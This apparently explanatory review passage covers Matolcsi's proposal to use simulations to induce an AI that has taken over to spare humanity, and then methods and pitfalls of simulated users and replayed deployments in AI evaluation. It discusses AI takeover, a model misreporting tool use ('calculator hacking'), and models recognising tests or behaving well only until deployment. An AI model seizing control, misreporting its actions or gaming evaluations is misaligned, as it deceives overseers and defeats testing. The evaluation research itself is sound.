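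Each simulation would need to contain only the Oracle and its inputs, and to run only long enough for the Oracle to answer and see the result, which would take much less computation than simulating a planet. Matolcsi suggests weighting each possibility by what is at stake in it. If there are a million copies but the real decision matters a billion times as much as a simulated one, the real decision should count a thousand times as much as all the copies together. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that a general-purpose predictor might come to believe it is in a simulation just by searching widely for explanations of its data, and might keep believing it whatever its users tell it to assume.

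### Paying simulated AIs to spare humanity

The same method could protect people. In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed on a mailing list that a friendly AI could use simulations to influence a hostile one. One objection was that the hostile AI could make itself unable to understand such incentives before it looked at the outside world. Bostrom later discussed Nelson's idea in his book *Superintelligence*, calling it "anthropic capture". *Conditioning Predictive Models* uses the same term for a predictor being manipulated by simulators. *Message to Any Future AI* tries to make a young AI uncertain whether its world is real, partly to persuade it to keep humans alive.

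Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) gives a detailed version of this idea. In its scenario, humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values and spreads through much of the universe. The superintelligence then simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI. If an AI takes over one of them but commits to leaving humans free on Earth for at least a billion years, the superintelligence gives it ten real planets. An AI that harms the humans gets at most a server to run on. The AI must make the commitment before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real.

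An AI that takes over our world might therefore spare us in case it is being tested. If it values all planets equally and thinks the probability that it is in such a test is q, it gains 10q planets on average by sparing humanity and gives up 1 − q. It should therefore spare us if q is greater than 1/11.

The number of tests needed depends on the probability p that humanity builds a friendly superintelligence. If each successful civilisation runs S tests, the offer is attractive when 10Sp is greater than 1 − p.

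| Chance that humanity succeeds | Tests per successful civilisation | Planets it must pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | At least 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 2⁷⁵ | 4 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²² |

The AI may lose more than this by sparing Earth, because doing so could also delay its expansion. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it at most one part in 100 million of the resources it could reach. That is far more than ten planets, but he thinks enough people would agree to make up the loss.

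Fidelity is probably the hardest requirement to meet. The simulation must convince an AI capable of taking over the world, and must run from before the takeover until the AI makes its commitment. Current models recognise many of the much shorter simulations that testers build for them. Matolcsi expects an advanced civilisation to do far better, and suggests real planets with evolved life and hidden observers as a last resort. The simulated people also raise an ethical problem, so Matolcsi would prefer them to be unconscious or played by willing outsiders. Otherwise, he would give them an afterlife good enough that they are glad to have existed.

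### Who can afford to make the offer

Nate Soares had argued against weaker versions of the idea in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. In Matolcsi's summary, Soares objects that present-day humans can't build a simulation that would fool a superintelligence, and that nobody can get half a universe by offering less than half of one in exchange. Matolcsi avoids both problems by leaving the simulations to a much later civilisation and asking for only one planet. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) claims that Soares's objections also fail if the simulators can remove evidence of the outside world even from the mathematics and logic available to the AI.

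In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares objected that successful civilisations might be too rare to have enough to offer. He assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which different outcomes happen in different branches of reality. Giving humanity a 20% chance expresses a person's own uncertainty and doesn't imply that humanity succeeds in 20% of the branches. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, it happens in only one branch in 2⁷⁵, and the survivors could hardly secure a single star for the others with everything they own. Matolcsi thinks that events such as a war over Taiwan could change the outcome much more easily. He would also count civilisations that separated from ours generations ago, but Soares replies that those have many more doomed populations to rescue.

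A hostile AI that has won could also run simulations of its own. One commenter points out that if humanity rarely wins, the AI can outnumber humanity's tests with little computation. Suppose humanity wins one time in a thousand. A victorious AI then has to run only one simulation for every ten tests that humanity would run after a victory to keep a young AI's belief that humans are testing it down to about 1%.

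Matolcsi replies that the hostile AI would also have to spend resources. If a young AI gains nothing in the hostile AI's simulations whatever it does, those simulations don't affect its choice, however many there are. It still compares humanity's offer with what it would lose by sparing one real planet. To change that choice, the hostile AI has to reward copies of the young AI for harming humans, and it has no reason to spend more than a planet's worth of resources to gain one planet. Some humans would give up much more than that to save Earth.

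Soares and several other commenters think the number of simulations shouldn't matter to a sensible AI. Offering ten planets to each of a million copies takes as many planets as offering ten million to one copy, and an AI that maximises its average gain would value the two offers equally. Matolcsi agrees about such an AI but doubts that the first one to take over will reason that way. An AI that gives more weight to the probability that it is in a simulation might respond better to a million small offers.

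Soares had also argued that survivors couldn't tell which hostile AIs had arisen in other branches, so they would waste most of what they offered on AIs that never existed. After a private discussion with Matolcsi, he conceded that this argument was wrong. The survivors could, for example, wait for a nearby alien species to create a hostile AI and use that as their sample. He still thinks the plan amounts to an AI selling conquered humans to aliens. Some buyers might treat those humans well because they had agreed to rescue each other's species, but Soares expects many to do whatever they like with them.

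## Simulated users and simulated deployments in AI evaluation

Before releasing an AI model, developers run it in simulated situations to find out how it will behave. They simulate the people it will serve and the setting it will work in. A test of a customer service agent, for example, needs a simulated customer who wants a refund and a database of orders for the agent to search. If either is unrealistic, the agent's score may be a poor guide to how it will do with real customers.

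### How simulated users differ from real ones

τ-bench is a widely used test of customer service agents, with 165 tasks about airline bookings and online orders. A language model plays the customer, following instructions such as to exchange a luggage set for the same one in red. This is a simulated user. At the end, software checks whether the agent has left the database in the right state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers instead, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time. The researchers then tried 31 language models as customers. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation, but the researchers attributed this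 to those models' trouble following the task instructions.

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later wasn't sure which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o played the same customer in full, polite sentences and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

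A clear customer spares the agent from working out what is missing, and a patient one gives it more chances to recover from a mistake. A competent user may even do some of the agent's work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real user who wanted a program to draw a sight over a video game and complained that it was "not updating". The simulated version of this user told the agent which function calls to fix. The model playing that user included code in its messages about 3.5 times as often as real users did. *ChatBench* (2025) reports a related problem with using GPT-4o to simulate people answering questions with an AI's help. Like the models that played schoolchildren, GPT-4o made too few human mistakes, so the simulation greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training the model on real users' conversations reduced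 the error.

Simulated users are also less likely than real ones to lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. A language model read each conversation up to a certain point and wrote the customer's next message. Its messages closely matched those of customers who eventually paid. Among customers who didn't, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest mostly shifted the error to the eventual buyers, whose simulated messages became too reluctant. A company that tested sales tactics this way would overestimate how well pressure works, because simulated customers kept considering the offer when real ones backed away.

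Simulated users can understate an agent's success rate as well as overstate it. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had people in four countries try 18 of the τ-bench retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. With Americans, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where it had failed all five runs with a simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three runs out of five. Part of these differences may be luck, since an agent that succeeds one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7).

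### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

The obvious remedy, telling the model to behave more like a person, can make it less similar to people overall. When Zhou and Sun's team instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, it became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people do. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale where different groups of people score 92.7 when compared with each other.

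*RealUserSim* instead bases its simulated users on 7,275 profiles drawn from real chatbot conversations. Using these profiles raised the rate at which the simulated users matched real users' behaviour from 24.2% to 45.3%, and lowered agents' success on τ-bench tasks by a little over 3% on average.

More human-like behaviour in a simulated user does not guarantee more accurate scores. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compared several methods on tasks where the agent succeeded with real people 61% of the time. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer, the agent's success rate was off by 21 percentage points with no persona, more than 30 with RealUserSim's profiles, and 12 with the paper's own method. When a small Llama model played the customer, using no persona gave the smallest error.

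### Whether the ranking of systems changes

Easy simulated users can change the ranking of agents if they help some agents more than others, as they might when a careful agent asks for missing details and a hasty one guesses.

| | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success when the customer gives every detail | 80% | 85% |
| Success when the customer leaves something out | 70% | 40% |
| Score with simulated customers, who leave something out 10% of the time | 79% | 80.5% |
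| Score with real customers, who do so 50% of the time | 75% | 62.5% |

The hasty agent narrowly wins the simulated test but does much worse with real customers.

Zhou and Hsu's team checked how often this happens with nine agents that build things such as websites and games. They ranked the agents by how satisfied real users seemed in about 1,000 sessions with each, then had six simulated users work with the same agents. The most accurate simulated user put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order, compared with 18 expected from guessing. The one with the highest overall score, which also counted resemblance to real users, got about 26 right.

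Of the simulated users, MIMESIS-9B, a model trained for the role, agreed least with the real ranking. Yet *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that it scored 94.0 on RealUserSim's test of human-like behaviour, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. In tests of search engines, *SimEval-IR* (2026) found that some kinds of realism matter more than others. Simulated users who clicked about as far down the results as real people tended to rank the engines better (a correlation of 0.43), while a realism score from a trained classifier hardly predicted how well they ranked the engines (0.09).

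Rankings from simulated users are more reliable in some other settings. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared people's preferences among AI models with simulated preferences, and the models' overall scores from the two correlated at 0.98 or more. *AutoSim* (2026) put about 82% of pairs of search systems in the same order as the official evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle people's emotions, the rankings from two simulated users correlated with human judgements at 0.82 and 0.70. But each simulated user favoured its own underlying model, and both ranked the two models that people liked best only in the middle. On this evidence, simulated users can identify weak systems but are less reliable for choosing between good ones.

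This kind of favouritism is easy to miss. Zhou and Hsu's team planted ten faults in simulated users, such as an instruction to go easy on one agent. Four existing methods for checking simulated users detected between zero and six of the faults, and none detected the favouritism. The team's own method detected all ten, but the team had also chosen the faults. Simulated users also misjudge agents' work when no fault has been planted. One that asked for a YouTube logo and banner called two agents' results "perfect", although one agent delivered the images and the other only wrote prompts for an image generator.

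### Replaying real conversations

Testers can start from real users' past conversations instead of inventing users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with a five-step method called deployment simulation.

1. Take a representative sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
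2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast for that kind.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and deceiving users about tool use. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

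That correlation is less impressive than it looks. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so a forecast of no change would probably also correlate well with the actual rates. The item mean predicted survey answers well for the same reason. Predicting changes is harder. In only 13 cases where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 could the simulation be compared with a standard set of tests, built from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the standard tests 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including those the standard tests don't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

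For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much. A developer could therefore treat the simulation mainly as a warning that a rate is about to change. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the strongest test of the method because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes, although they had revised the method after the model's release.

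The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find the cause, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, so that any remaining difference from real use had to come from the test environment and not from changes in what users asked. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the test software generated replies differently from the live product, a difference they say they have since fixed.

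Models rarely identify a replayed conversation as a test. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of evaluation awareness, the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own past conversations, so a new model might still detect that a different model had written the earlier replies.

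### What replay saves and what it misses

Inventing a convincing setting can take most of a test's budget, as the earlier realism experiments showed. Replay avoids most of that work because real users have already supplied the spelling mistakes, odd requests and changes of subject. The tester only has to generate and grade one reply, and doesn't have to anticipate each way a model might fail. A later analysis concluded that the automatic search in step 3 would have found calculator hacking before users encountered it in GPT-5.1.

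Outsiders usually can't get a company's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. About 64% of the time, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more.

Rare disasters are harder to cover. A tester needs about 3/p conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs at rate p. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, that is 30 million, and a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Testers could replay more of the conversations where failure seems likely and correct the estimate for the oversampling. But that doesn't help if the failure depends on something the old model couldn't do, since no old conversation would include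 it. A model that behaves well until it sees unmistakable proof of real use could also pass the test.

Replay also stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would continue the conversation. Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts for ordinary chats. But an agent may take hundreds of consecutive actions, and each can depend on files, websites and databases that have changed since the original session. Letting an untested model act on live systems would risk causing the harm the test is meant to prevent.

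One solution is to have a language model simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI's researchers tried this with about 120,000 of their colleagues' sessions with Codex, a coding agent. They gave the model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The realism win rate rose from 11.6% without these aids to 49.5% with all of them, almost the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell simulated sessions from real ones. GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the results, so a stronger model might still notice a difference.

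Working from real sessions also preserves failures that a tester might leave out. *When Simulation Lies* argues that tests of tool-using agents wrongly assume clean inputs and reliable tools. It lists 22 kinds of disruption based on documented problems. For instance, a user's typo can lead an agent to call a tool that doesn't exist.

### Splitting a budget between more tests and better ones

Suppose an evaluator has $4,000 to test whether a model gives in to pressure from users. An ordinary simulated test costs $1 and a much more realistic one costs $20. The model gives in 10% of the time in real use, 9% in the realistic tests, and only 4% in the ordinary tests, because it recognises most of those as tests. The evaluator also wants to find a failure that happens once in 1,000 tests of either kind.

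| Plan | Typical error in the estimated rate | Chance of seeing the rare failure |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 ordinary tests | 6.0 points | 98% |
| 200 realistic tests | 2.3 points | 18% |
| 2,000 ordinary and 100 realistic tests | 3.0 points | 88% |

The third plan estimates the rate from the realistic tests alone and uses all 2,100 tests to look for the rare failure. It does nearly as well on each goal as the better of the other two plans. Adding ordinary tests would not improve the first plan's estimate, which would still be 4% after a million of them. The split also lets the evaluator notice that the two kinds of test give different results, which neither of the other plans does.

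The best split depends on numbers the evaluator won't know at first. If a small batch of each kind of test gives similar results, the evaluator can probably spend most of the budget on the cheap tests. If the model behaves differently in the realistic tests, the evaluator should spend more on those.

### What an evaluator should report

Readers need to know which parts of a test, such as the user, the tools or the grader, were simulated and by which models. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, changing only the model that played the customer moved the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The description of the user can matter even more. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), simulated clients preferred one revision of a contract by 17 percentage points. Without the clients' personal descriptions, the other revision won by nearly 16 points,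 although the prompts also differed in other ways.

The evaluator should also show that the simulation is accurate in the respect that the conclusion depends on. Claiming that an agent will resolve 78% of requests requires evidence that success rates with simulated users match those with people. If the claim is only that one agent is better than another, the simulation just has to rank agents correctly. Evidence that simulated users write like people is not enough to support either claim.

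Comparing a simulation with a simple baseline shows how much the simulation adds. For a simulated user with an elaborate persona, the baseline could be the same model without a persona, which sometimes gave more accurate success rates in Kantharuban and Mueller's comparison. For a forecast about a new model, the baseline could be the previous model's rate. OpenAI's researchers included that comparison even though it was unflattering. Without it, a reader might have taken the correlation of 0.91 as proof that the forecasts were better than guesswork.

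The last requirement is to check the results against real people or real use. Zhou and Sun's team suggest using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard cases. The evaluator should report whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same. About 100 conversations with people are enough to detect an error of 14 points, roughly the largest in their study, but detecting an error of 3 points as clearly would take about 2,300.

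People should also check the grading. In the τ-bench study, participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the software marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those it marked as successes. Participants may miss errors that the software catches, so neither verdict is always right, but a disagreement this large needs explaining before anyone relies on the score.

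Sometimes nobody can check a simulation against the real world in time, for example because the product doesn't exist yet. Zhu and colleagues handle this by presenting the results of their twelve industry studies as hypotheses to test on people.
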